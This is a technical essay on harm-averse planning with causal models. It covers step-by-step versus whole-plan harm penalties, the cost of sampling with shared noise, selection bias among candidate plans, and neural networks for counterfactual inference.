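An agent that sees the current state before each decision doesn't have to fix the whole plan in advance. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process. In each state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ with a known probability, and receives a reward $R(a,s,s')$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent can work backwards from the last step, storing one value for each state and action. The Bellman equation links these values from one step to the next. Solving it takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

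Richens and colleagues propose a harm-averse version, with the treatment of depression as a possible application:

$$Q_\lambda(a,s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a,s)\Bigl[R(a,s,s')-\lambda\,h(a,s,s')+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_\lambda(a',s')\Bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The harm of one step is

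$$h(a,s,s')=E\bigl[\max\{0,\;\bar R-R(a,s,s')\}\;\big|\;a,s,s'\bigr],$$

where $\bar R$ is the reward that the default action would have brought from the same state with the same noise. The default depends on the current state: for a patient, it might be the standard treatment for their present condition.

This takes little computation if the one-step coupling is known. For every state and action, the agent averages the loss over pairs of next states, one for the action and one for the default. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, that takes at most $|S|^3|A|$ terms. The agent then subtracts $\lambda$ times the result from the reward and solves an ordinary Markov decision process.

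*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* also penalizes harm step by step, but it uses the harm rate. It estimates how likely each action is to do worse than a reference action in the patient's current state, subtracts $\beta$ times that probability from the reward, and runs a standard learning algorithm on the adjusted data. The test used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each covering 60 months. With $\beta=7$, the estimated harm rate fell from 27% to between 6.5% and 7.7%, depending on the assumed coupling, and the average outcome fell by 16% to 19%.

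### The safety valve

Richens and colleagues' agent may fail to avoid delayed harm, although they expect it to reject actions that bring a higher total reward at too high a ratio of harm to benefit. Suppose an agent looks after a boiler, and the default at each step is to leave everything alone. At the first step, the agent removes the safety valve. This has no immediate effect on its reward, which is 0, the same as under the default. At the second step, the boiler explodes whatever the agent does, for a loss of 10. The harm penalty is zero at this step too, because the agent's action is compared with the default in the current state, where the valve is already gone. The agent is therefore never penalized for the explosion, although following the default from the start would have prevented it.

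The agent still has a reason to keep the valve, because the Bellman equation carries the loss of 10 back to the first step. But the agent counts that loss once, like any other loss of reward, instead of $1+\lambda$ times.

This matters when removing the valve also has benefits. Suppose running the boiler without the valve earns an extra 3 in four cases out of five and causes the explosion in the fifth. The expected benefit is 2.4 and the expected harm is 2. An agent with $\lambda=1$ requires twice as much benefit as harm, so it should keep the valve. The step-by-step agent calculates a net gain of 0.4 and no harm, so it removes the valve at any $\lambda$. The harm–benefit guarantee fails even though the agent has a perfect causal model and makes no calculation errors.

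Counting harm step by step can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose an operation lowers a patient's utility by 2 units this month and raises it by 10 next month. Everyone who has it ends up 8 units better off, but the agent counts a harm of 2 in the first month. If $\lambda$ is above 4, it refuses to operate.

The HIV experiment could not have revealed a delayed harm, because its harm rate is an average of one-step comparisons. The same is true of the paper's theoretical bound on harm, which limits how far the learned policy's harm can differ from that of the policy with the best penalised reward, since both policies could remove the valve.

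Impact regularisers, which penalise an AI system for side effects on its surroundings, can have the same problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that a baseline of doing nothing from the current step onwards ignores all of the agent's earlier actions. One remedy, used in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), is to simulate the future at each step. The agent compares what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing with what would happen if it did nothing at all. In the boiler example, the agent then receives the whole penalty for the explosion when it removes the valve.

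Besides requiring extra simulation, the remedy can penalize the agent for harm that its plan would prevent. If the agent removes the valve to fit a better one at the next step, the simulation assumes it does nothing after the removal, so it is penalized for an explosion that will never happen. The 2021 paper gives the example of an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing. It suggests simulating the agent's own policy instead of inaction, but then the penalty depends on the policy that the agent is still trying to choose.

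*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compares whole sequences of actions. Its robot controller simulates a new plan and its current plan with the same noise, and switches only if the probability that the new plan does worse is below a set limit. This detects the danger of removing the valve if the removal and the explosion both fall within the planning period. But the controller replans after every action and always compares the new plan with its latest one, so with a limit of 5%, ten successive switches could produce a plan that does worse than the original in up to half of cases. The limit also applies only to the probability of harm, not its size. The paper describes experiments to test the controller but reports no results.

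### Harm over a whole plan

To handle both the valve and the operation correctly, the agent has to compare total rewards. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$ under the agent's plan, and $\bar r_t$ the reward at that step if the agent had followed the default from the beginning, with the same noise. The expected harm of a plan with $T$ steps is

$$E\Bigl[\max\Bigl\{0,\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar r_t-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Bigr\}\Bigr].$$

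With this definition the harm–benefit guarantee applies to the whole plan, because benefit minus harm again equals the difference in expected total reward.

The maximum applies to the totals, so the agent can't split the harm into separate penalties for each step. At each step it has to track the actual state $s_t$ alongside the state $\bar s_t$ that the default would have reached, and the difference $d_t$ between the default's total reward so far and its own. It incurs the penalty $\lambda\max\{0,d_T\}$ at the end. In the boiler example, after the first step the valve is gone in the actual state and in place in the default state, and $d=0$. If the boiler then explodes, $d$ rises to 10, so the harm is 10. In the operation example, $d$ is 2 after the first month and −8 after the second, so there is no harm.

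This construction turns the problem back into a Markov decision process, but a much larger one. Each state in the new process combines a pair of original states with a value of $d$, and there are up to $|S|^2$ such pairs. With 1,000 original states, 50 steps and whole-number rewards from −10 to 10, there are a million pairs and 2,001 possible values of $d$, or about two billion combinations. Many of them may be unreachable, especially if the agent's actions affect only a small part of the world. If the model describes each state as a list of yes-or-no facts, pairing states only doubles the length of the list but squares the number of possible states.

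The number of possible values of the running total $d$ can grow exponentially with the number of steps if the rewards are large numbers, or if discounting makes them fractions that seldom add up to the same total. Exact harm is then #P-hard to compute, even for a single plan. For example, suppose the default pays a different whole-number amount each day if a coin lands heads, while the agent's plan pays a fixed sum $K$. The harm is the average amount by which the default's total exceeds $K$. Subtracting the harm at $K+1$ from the harm at $K$ gives the probability that the default's total is above $K$. Computing that probability means counting the sets of payments that add up to more than $K$, which is #P-complete. Rounding the rewards to small whole numbers avoids this difficulty but introduces some error.

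### The history the agent never sees

A simulator can run both histories and show the agent both states, but in the real world the agent observes only its own state, not $\bar s_t$ or the default's total reward. The standard model for planning with such hidden information is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent bases its decisions on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states.

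The agent updates its belief by abduction at every step, because its observations are evidence about the noise that both histories share. For example, if the boiler explodes after the agent removes the valve, the agent learns that the pressure surged and can infer that the valve would have released the pressure. The agent's choices affect how much it learns, since some actions may reveal more about the noise than others.

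The problem is easier when the agent can work out all the relevant noise from what it sees, because it can then calculate the default history exactly. For example, once Alice's investment assistant knows how the market moved, it can calculate what the untouched investment would have earned, provided that its own trades don't move the market. It then needs only the paired states and the difference in rewards.

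The problem is also easier if the two histories have independent noise. The agent's observations then give no information about the default's history, so the agent can compute the distribution of the default's total reward in advance and track only its own state and total reward. But this assumption is usually wrong, and it would even make the default plan appear harmful compared with itself, because one run could earn less reward than the other by chance.

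Between these extremes, the agent may face the full difficulty of planning under partial observation. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that such planning is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is at most the number of states. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon later showed that some versions with no limit on the number of steps are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. An ordinary Markov decision process with the same number of states can be solved in polynomial time.

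Whole-plan harm is no harder than PSPACE if the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the model. The agent can go through every possible history one at a time and keep only running totals, which takes a lot of time but little memory. Nobody appears to have proved a matching lower bound. The general hardness result doesn't provide one, because in the 1987 proof the agent's actions change the hidden state. A harm-averse agent's actions change only its own rewards and what it learns about the noise, not what would have happened under the default, and this restriction might allow a faster method. The #P-hardness result for large rewards doesn't provide a matching bound either, since #P-hard problems can be easier than PSPACE-complete ones. An agent can avoid the exact calculation by sampling both histories with shared noise or by using bounds on harm in Markov decision processes.

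## How far can simulation replace exact inference?

An agent that can run its causal model forwards can estimate harm without summing over every noise setting. It draws noise at random, runs both the plan and the default on each draw, and averages the losses. For treatment 2, the average is close to the exact harm of 0.1.

By Hoeffding's inequality, if every loss is between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of $n$ samples is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. So 18,445 samples are enough to keep the error to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, a figure also given in *9.7 Stochastic Simulation*, part of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence. The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables, so a model with 100 genetic variants and $10^{30}$ types of patient needs no more samples than one with eight types. Each sample takes only two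 runs of the equations. If the model is correct, an agent can therefore use paired simulation to estimate harm before it acts, in polynomial time and to within a fixed additive error.

Estimating harm by sampling doesn't contradict the hardness results for exact harm, because each further decimal place takes 100 times as many samples. Donselaar (2018), in *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time*, analyses the problem of deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold, given that the two differ by at least $\varepsilon$. A single sample followed by a weighted coin toss gives the right answer with probability at least $1/2+\varepsilon/2$. Repeating this makes the answer reliable when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, but in the hard cases the difference can be as small as $2^{-100}$.

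Simulation also does not make the search for a plan any easier. With four actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion possible plans. Taking 157,000 samples per plan would be enough for 95% confidence in all the estimates at once, but the agent would still have to simulate every plan.

### Keeping the noise the same

Programmers usually share noise between two runs by giving both the same seed, the number that determines a random number generator's sequence of draws. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why this can fail. In their example, a simulated epidemic includes a placebo vaccine that protects nobody, but the program makes an extra draw for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked. Every later event then gets a different random number from the one it had without the vaccine. As a result, some people fall ill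 in one run and not in the other, and a harm estimate would wrongly attribute illnesses to the placebo.

One way to align the noise between two simulation runs is to compute each random draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3". The same event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before it. A placebo, meaning an action that should have no effect, can help test the alignment. Any difference in outcomes reveals misaligned noise, though identical outcomes don't prove that the noise is aligned.

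Harm depends on how the actual and counterfactual outcomes are coupled, so misaligned noise makes an estimate of harm wrong, whereas it only makes an estimate of expected utility less precise. For example, if the agent compared untreated patients with themselves using separate random draws, it would find a harm of 0.25 instead of zero.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, compared shared and independent random draws in a simulator that can replay any moment of a fire with and without one firefighting agent's work. In this simulator, firefighting never increases the burning. With shared draws, none of the measured contributions was negative. With independent draws, 46.9% were negative and the variance was 934 times as large. Using the independent draws to calculate harm would wrongly attribute extra burning to the firefighters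 in nearly half of the samples.

Those figures are for replays of a single step. When Moghaddasi replayed fires to the end to see how each of an agent's 20 possible actions affected the total damage, even 256 replays per action were too few to rank the actions reliably. Shared noise doesn't cancel chance events that affect the two histories differently, and over many steps their combined effect can outweigh that of one action.

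### How the cost grows with harm aversion

The agent's score for a plan is its utility minus $\lambda$ times its harm, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in the harm shifts the score by $\lambda\varepsilon$. To keep that shift within a tolerance $\tau$, the agent must know the harm to within $\tau/\lambda$. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

$$n\ge\frac{\lambda^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\tau^2}$$

samples, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of a larger error. The table uses $\tau=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, and assumes that each run takes a millisecond.

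| Harm aversion $\lambda$ | Samples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 | 37 seconds |
| 10 | 1.8 million | 1 hour |
| 100 | 184 million | 4.3 days |

These figures cover only the harm term. If the agent also estimates utility from the same runs, each sampled score can range from $-\lambda$ to 1, and $1+\lambda$ replaces $\lambda$ in the formula. That quadruples the computation at $\lambda=1$ but adds 2% at $\lambda=100$.

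Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible, but losses vary much less under the plans that a very harm-averse agent would accept. Such a plan's benefit must be at least $1+\lambda$ times its harm, and with utilities between 0 and 1 the benefit can't exceed 1, so the harm is at most $1/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda=100$ that is about 0.01, and an estimate based on the actual variance needs at most about 3.8 million samples. For acceptable plans, the number of samples needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda$ once $\lambda$ is large. To use fewer samples, the agent has to estimate the variance from the samples it has drawn, which is risky if they don't yet include the rare cases that cause most of the harm.

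### When the outcome is already known

Judging harm after the fact takes more draws, because rejection sampling discards every draw that doesn't match what happened. For the untreated patient who died in the first section's drug example, 48% of draws match, so 18,445 usable samples take about 38,000 draws. But if a patient's record contains 30 monthly readings, each equally likely to be high or low, only about one draw in a billion matches the record, and the same accuracy takes about 20 trillion draws. This is true even of an ordinary record, because every possible record of that length is equally improbable.

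No other method is fast in every case unless P equals NP. Suppose the drug kills exactly the patients for whom a formula $F$ is true, and untreated patients live exactly when they have genetic variant A. If a patient takes the drug and dies, the harm is the probability that the patient had A, given that $F$ is true.

Suppose a fast method could estimate this probability with an error always below 0.5. If $F$ has any solutions, an estimate of 0.5 or more would prove that at least one of them includes A, and a lower estimate would prove that at least one does not. One could fix A accordingly, then do the same for each remaining variant in turn, which would produce a complete solution if $F$ has one. A quick check of the result would then show whether $F$ has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

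In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) give the general result that approximating a conditional probability in any sense is NP-hard, even with a single observation. Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a fast randomised method that is usually right would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, and few researchers believe such algorithms exist.

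Sampling works before the act but fails afterwards, because the agent then needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of "harm and this record" divided by the probability of "this record". If both are around one in a billion, estimates with an additive error of 0.01 are useless, and the agent needs each to within a small percentage of its true value. That accuracy can be hard to reach. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) shows that counting a formula's solutions is intractable even for very restricted kinds of formula, including some whose solvability is easy to decide, and that for most of these kinds even an approximate count is intractable.

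Dagum and Luby also found a fast algorithm for networks without extreme conditional probabilities, meaning that no variable's chances change too drastically with the values of its causes. This algorithm is poorly suited to structural causal models because their equations are exact. Once the causes and the noise are fixed, every outcome has probability 0 or 1. Likelihood weighting, a common improvement on rejection sampling, keeps every sample and weights it by the probability of the observation given the rest of the sample. With exact equations, the weight is 1 if the noise fits the observation and 0 if it doesn't, so the method reduces to rejection sampling.

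Abduction is easy if the agent observes every variable and each noise term affects only one of them, because the agent can then work out the noise in each equation separately. An agent that acts many times can also spread the work over time with a particle filter, which keeps a set of possible noise histories, called particles. After each observation, the filter copies the histories that fit well and drops those that fit badly. This suits tracking what would have happened under the default. But after a surprising observation, most of the particles may be copies of a few histories, so 1,000 particles may contain little more information than ten.

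### Harms that the samples miss

An estimate can be right on average and still be too low most of the time. Suppose a plan kills one person in 10,000 who would otherwise have lived. An agent that acts on a single simulation with 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of seeing no such death and estimating the harm as zero. In the other 10% of simulations, the estimate is at least ten times too high, which keeps the average correct.

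A one-in-10,000 risk of a death still matters if the agent acts often, because it amounts to an expected 100 deaths in a million decisions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent when very many people use a system.

The number of samples needed to estimate a small probability to within a given percentage is inversely proportional to that probability. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates failure rates of AI systems, puts the number of runs needed for 10% accuracy at about ten million when the failure probability is 1 in 100,000. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a controller for the Go2 robot that fails in about 0.036% of simulated runs, so observing 100 failures takes about 280,000 runs. At that rate, 50 trials on a real robot would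 have a 98% chance of showing no failures.

The agent can't calculate in advance how many samples it needs, because the number depends on the probability it is estimating. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that even deciding whether the number is finite is NP-hard, since no amount of sampling is enough when the probability is zero. One practical rule is to continue until the harm has appeared a set number of times. If the plan is harmless, the agent will never reach that number, so it also needs a limit on sampling.

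When the agent stops sampling, it should use an upper confidence limit on the probability of harm instead of the estimate. If $n$ samples contain no harm, the 95% upper limit for an all-or-nothing harm is about $3/n$. After 1,000 harmless samples the limit is 0.003, and an agent that weights harm by $\lambda=100$ would subtract 0.3 from the plan's score. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless samples.

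### Choosing the plan that looks safest

Comparing plans by simulation creates another bias, because the lowest harm estimate tends to be too low. Suppose harm is all or nothing, 20 plans each have a 0.1 probability of causing it, and the agent simulates each plan 100 times independently. Each plan's estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the plan with the lowest one, which averages about 0.048, less than half the true figure. The chosen plan is no safer than the others, and its samples happened to include fewer harmful outcomes.

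The error can break the harm–benefit guarantee. If each plan has a benefit of 0.25, the true ratio of benefit to harm is 2.5, and an agent with $\lambda=2$ should reject them all because it requires a ratio of 3. But if the agent estimates a plan's harm at 0.048, the ratio appears to be above 5 and the agent accepts the plan. Searching more plans makes this worse because there are more chances to underestimate harm.

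Drawing fresh samples for the chosen plan removes the bias, because those samples didn't influence the choice. But the bias returns if the agent keeps testing plans until one passes. With 100 fresh samples per test and a pass mark of 0.05, a plan with a harm of 0.1 passes about 6% of the time. If the agent tests up to 20 such plans, at least one passes about 70% of the time.

Confidence limits that hold for all 20 plans at once avoid this. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 100 samples per plan and 95% confidence, each limit is 0.17 above the estimate, so the plan that looks safest gets a limit of about 0.22. Reducing that margin to 0.01 takes about 30,000 samples per plan. Using the same noise settings for every plan can also help. If the plans harm people in mostly the same situations, their estimates rise and fall together, so one plan is less likely to look safer than the others by luck.

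### Drawing the dangerous cases on purpose

Importance sampling lets an agent estimate the probability of rare harms with fewer samples. The agent draws dangerous situations more often than they really occur and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has an allergy that makes a drug fatal, and the drug kills nobody else. The agent draws half of its simulated patients with the allergy and weights each of them by $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. About 500 of 1,000 samples then show the harm, and the estimate is within about 3% of 0.0001 in a typical run. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million samples for the same accuracy.

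The agent has to know which patients the drug could harm. Suppose another patient in 10,000 takes a second medicine that also makes the drug fatal, and the agent draws these patients only at their natural rate. In about 95% of simulations, none of them appears among the 500 or so patients without the allergy. The estimate is then about 0.0001, half the true harm, and the samples vary so little that it looks precise. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It warns that a sampling method can find many more failures and still give a poor estimate if it neglects some of the ways to fail.

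A partial safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the samples from the true distribution, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, and the agent can again calculate a valid confidence limit. The limit may be wide, but it allows for dangers the agent did not think of. Weights multiply over the steps of a plan, so if the agent mixes the distributions separately at each step, a weight of up to 2 per step can grow to about a million over 20 steps. It is therefore better to choose the distribution once for the whole run.

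### A robot controller built on shared noise

WhatIf, the robot controller from Yang and colleagues that compares each new plan with its current one, bases its planning on paired simulation. It infers hidden physical properties, such as mass and friction, from what the robot has observed. It then samples a complete physical situation, including the random disturbances, and runs every candidate plan in it. WhatIf has to learn its simulator from data, which adds further errors.

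If two plans' returns have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, simulating both with the same noise multiplies the number of runs needed to compare their averages by $1-\rho$. Similar plans tend to succeed or fail for the same physical reasons, so their correlation may be close to 1. At 0.99, the controller needs a hundredth as many runs. Harm estimates benefit too, because the variance of the losses is never greater than that of the paired differences. Simulator errors that affect both plans equally also cancel.

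Pairing cuts the variance of the difference in survival from 0.41 to 0.21 for treatment 1, but doesn't reduce it for treatment 2, because the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would recover untreated. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, tested pairing while training a language-model agent to use office tools that sometimes failed. Sharing the failures between attempts at the same task raised the final success rate by 5.1 percentage points on average over three pairs of training runs, but learning speed missed the target Sakib had set in advance. Sakib also constructed a case in which pairing makes comparisons of rewards more precise but more than doubles the variance of the learning signal. Pairing is also impossible when the noise can't be controlled, as with failures of a live website.

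Sharing noise doesn't determine which coupling is right, and neither can outcome data, as with the hospital's survival rates. Yang and colleagues prove this for WhatIf with two models that fit the same data. In the first, both actions produce the outcome $u$, a standard normal noise term. In the second, one action produces $u$ and the other produces $-u$. Switching actions never changes the outcome in the first model, but makes it worse half the time in the second.

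WhatIf therefore gets its coupling from its own structure. To keep the inferred situation independent of the action, its training includes a test that predicts the outcome of another action, infers the situation from that prediction, and checks that the original action still leads to the original outcome. However, both models in the proof pass this test perfectly, since flipping the sign twice restores $u$. The test can detect an inconsistent model, but it doesn't show which coupling is true. Training on pairs of runs from a physics simulator can supply a coupling, provided that the simulator keeps its noise aligned when the actions differ.

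WhatIf limits the probability of harm to $\epsilon$, but it counts a new plan as harmful in a situation only if the plan's return falls below the current plan's by more than a tolerance, $\delta$. Small losses can therefore accumulate even if $\epsilon$ is zero. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.5, and each new plan returns 0.4 less than the current one in 95% of situations and 10 more in the rest. The average change is a gain of 0.12 and no loss exceeds the tolerance, so the controller switches and the switch doesn't count as harmful. After ten such switches that affect the same situations, the robot does 4 units worse than under the original plan in 95% of situations.

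An agent that used harm-penalised utility with the original plan as the default would have refused even the first switch at any $\lambda$ above about 0.3. WhatIf can't cycle through plans like the hospital in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, at least while its beliefs stay the same, because each switch must raise the expected return after a deduction for the model's uncertainty. But a rising average doesn't prevent growing losses for most cases. To prevent them, the controller could run the original plan as a third branch on the same noise and count the losses since the start. This would take one more run per sample.

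The controller is also subject to the bias from choosing among many plans, because it estimates harm from the same samples it uses to pick the best candidates. With 50 samples and a 5% limit, a plan with a true harm rate of 10% would pass about 11% of the time. Among 20 such plans with independent errors, at least one would pass about 91% of the time, although shared noise should make the errors less independent.

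Yang and colleagues propose measuring how often a switch lowers the return compared with the plan it replaced, using the same seed, and checking that rate against $\epsilon$. This would reveal harm that the controller underestimated at a single switch, including harm missed because of lucky samples, but not losses that accumulate over several switches.

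## Can a trained network do the counterfactual inference?

An agent can prepare for queries that need a lot of computation by training a neural network on simulated cases, so that each later query takes only one pass through the network. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because it spreads the computation used in training over all the later queries.

For the patient with 30 monthly readings, rejection sampling needs about 20 trillion draws to judge harm. The agent could instead train a network on ten million simulated patients. It would run each patient through both the treatment and the default with the same noise, and record the readings, the outcome and the loss. It would keep every draw, since each simulated patient is a valid example for their own record. It would then train the network to predict the loss from the readings and outcome. The prediction with the smallest mean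 squared error is the average loss among patients with the same record, which is the harm $h(a,x,y)$.

Ten million patients cover less than 1% of the possible records, so the network usually has to estimate a real patient's harm from patients with similar readings. This works if similar records involve similar harm, but not if harm depends on an intricate combination of readings, as in the formulas behind the hardness results.

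Training doesn't remove that hardness, because it only selects which fixed program the network runs on inputs of a given size. If networks of polynomial size could estimate harm after the fact in every causal model, with an error always below 0.5, they could solve every problem in NP. The assumption NP ⊄ P/poly, which the treewidth results also use, rules that out. A network that is too small for its task will therefore make errors however long it is trained, although it may still do well on the causal models an agent meets in practice.

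### Networks for a single causal model

Early work trained networks for one causal model at a time. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) assumed a known causal graph with no hidden common causes and replaced each equation with a network. They applied the method to brain scans and images of handwritten digits. If a network is invertible, the agent can run it backwards to recover the noise exactly. *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (Khemakhem, 2020) also uses this approach. Invertible networks need a lot of computation for images, so Pawlowski and colleagues also trained encoders, which estimate the noise from an image and its causes. A counterfactual then takes one pass to infer the noise and another to predict the new outcome.

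An encoder can give too narrow a range of explanations. The usual training method, variational inference, penalises it heavily for proposing noise that doesn't fit the record, but only lightly for missing noise that does. For example, a patient who died on treatment 2 is equally likely to have been robust, which gives a harm of 1, or frail, which gives a harm of 0, so the expected harm is one half. An encoder that can express only one cluster of explanations may settle on "robust" or "frail" and give a harm of 1 or 0 instead.

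Invertible networks avoid this problem, but their architecture fixes the coupling. With a single numerical outcome, the network's output normally rises with the noise, so a patient at the 30th percentile without treatment is also at the 30th percentile with it. In Yang and colleagues' second model, one action produces $u$ and the other $-u$. An invertible network of this kind would fit the data perfectly but predict no harm from switching actions, when the true expected harm is about 0.8. Neither paper measured harm.

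### Networks trained across many causal models

A hospital that doesn't know its causal model can use a network trained on many different causal models. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) describe the training in *Causal Foundation Models*. At each step, the designer draws a random causal model, generates a dataset from it, and asks the network a causal question about a new case. The network receives only the dataset and the question, and the designer scores it by the probability it gave to the correct answer. After training, the hospital supplies its own records as input, and the network's weights stay fixed. *Do-PFN* (2025), which presents one of the first such networks, calls this amortising at the level of the dataset. Expectation-maximisation, by contrast, has to refit its models for every new dataset.

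This scoring rule heavily penalises a network that gives a true answer almost no probability, so it discourages the narrowness that affects encoders. But the network's answers still depend on which causal models the designer chose for training. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) warns that a mismatch between those models and the real process can bias the predictions.

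Most of these networks don't estimate what a harm-averse agent needs:

| Network | What it estimates | Can an agent compute harm from it? |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | the expected outcome under each action | no, it gives only average effects |
| Do-PFN | the distribution of outcomes under each action separately | only by assuming a coupling |
| CausalFM | the distribution of the difference between a person's two outcomes | yes, if utility is proportional to the outcome |
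| Jointly trained networks | the joint distribution of both outcomes | yes |
| Bellot and Dhir's network | a range of values for a counterfactual probability | yes, for the harm rate with few variables |

Every "yes" in the table depends on the couplings in the training models. CausalFM, from *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), uses training models built to satisfy the assumptions needed to identify an effect. Those assumptions can make an average effect computable from data, but they generally don't determine the coupling.

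Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, point out that Do-PFN, CausalPFN and the related network UWYK learn only one outcome per person, and so by default treat a person's two outcomes as independent. That assumption gives both of the hospital's drugs a harm of 0.1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer treatment 1.

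A simulator can generate both outcomes for every simulated person, so Danisman and colleagues retrained the three networks to predict the pair. A grid of $K$ possible outcomes becomes a grid of $K^2$ pairs, so they used coarser grids, with some intervals up to 32 times as wide, to keep the amount of computation similar. On six simulated causal scenarios, the jointly trained versions of Do-PFN and UWYK improved a score for 95% prediction intervals by 55% to 77%. The original networks still scored worse when they were given the true correlation between the two outcomes. The joint version of CausalPFN did worse than the original on these scenarios, unless both used the same grid.

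They also used real data on twins, treating one twin's outcome as the other's counterfactual. Twins are a rare case in which researchers can observe something close to both outcomes. Joint training reduced the mean squared error by 22% to 48% compared with a baseline that averaged over all the correlations the data allowed.

Danisman and colleagues did not measure harm. Their interval score gives little information about rare losses. A correct central 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% of cases, so it could entirely exclude a harm to one patient in 100.

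Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, try to report the uncertainty about the coupling. The models they use for training cover all causal models with discrete variables. Bellot and Dhir prove that the range of the network's answers converges to the exact interval as the dataset grows. One of their test queries is the probability that the outcome would be good under one action and bad under another, which can serve as a harm rate.

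Suppose doctors gave a drug to half of their patients, and 80% of the treated and 50% of the untreated survived. Without a trial, unseen differences between the two groups could explain those figures, so the share of patients whom the drug would kill could be anywhere from 0 to $0.25+0.10=0.35$. A correctly trained network should spread its answers over that range. A cautious agent would use the upper end, because the average depends on how often each coupling occurred in training.

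Bellot and Dhir's network took 4 to 25 milliseconds per query, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 seconds for a sampling method. Its intervals contained the true value in at least 99% of tests, but they tested it only on models with two yes-or-no variables. The general models they train it on need as many noise values as the canonical ones described earlier, so a variable with five yes-or-no causes would need billions of them.

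### A graph network trained on counterfactual pairs

In *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Stumpf and Quinzan (2026) train a graph neural network to predict what would have happened to a particular individual, without giving the network the causal graph. Each node represents a variable and holds a list of numbers, which it updates using messages from its neighbours. The calculation has three stages.

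The network first reads a set of context records, usually 100. It links all the variables within each record and collects a summary for each variable. It then adds these summaries to the record of the individual in question. Finally, it passes messages between that record and a counterfactual copy in which one variable has a new value. Each variable is linked to its own copy, as in a twin network, but without separate nodes for the noise. For each variable, the network outputs a mixture of three normal distributions. The computation for one query grows at most with the square of the number of variables, so going from 10 variables to 30 multiplies it by at most nine.

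Training uses counterfactual pairs, each of which matches an individual's record with the true record of what would have happened to them under the change. Only a simulator can supply such pairs. One test used a model of German loan applicants with seven variables, including income, savings and loan amount. Stumpf and Quinzan compared the network with several earlier methods, most of which received the true causal graph or at least the causal order of the variables. To make the comparison fair, they also gave those methods the same counterfactual pairs.

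| Method on the loan data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Graph network trained on pairs from the loan model | 0.000066 |
| Best earlier method, with the true graph and the same pairs | 0.000104 |
| Graph network trained only on random causal models | 0.0103 |
| Best earlier method fitted to 100 records, with an estimated graph | 0.0107 |
| Copying the actual record and changing only the chosen variable | 0.0143 |
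| Predicting the average result of the change for everyone | 0.132 |

The first row shows how well the network can do when its designer already has a simulator of the target model. The third row corresponds to an agent in an unfamiliar setting. The error there is about 157 times as large as in the first row, and only 28% lower than the error from copying. Training on random models helped more on some other benchmarks, such as a linear model with five variables, where the error was a fifth of that from copying.

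Stumpf and Quinzan also trained the network on graphs with 10 variables and tested it on graphs with up to 30. They describe its performance on the larger graphs as strong. When retrained for each graph size, the network beat the best earlier method in 25 of 35 combinations of graph size and equation type, but the version trained only on 10 variables did so in just 10 of the 35.

In a simple model with a known exact answer, the network's uncertainty was nearly correct. As the context grew from 5 records to 250, its predicted standard deviation fell from 0.59 to 0.44, while the correct one fell from 0.57 to 0.44. The network was overconfident outside its training conditions. When it was trained with 100 context records and then given just one, its 90% intervals contained the true value only 10% to 35% of the time.

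Another test used networks meant to alter chest X-ray images to show a different patient sex, age, disease status or viewing direction, but left one of these features out of their training. When that feature was sex, a classifier recognised the new sex in at most about 4% of images. Returning the original image scored 1.6%, so the networks had left the patient's sex almost unchanged. Stumpf and Quinzan liken the result to random guessing, but guessing would succeed about half the time. An agent relying on such a network could conclude that an action makes no difference, and so does no harm.

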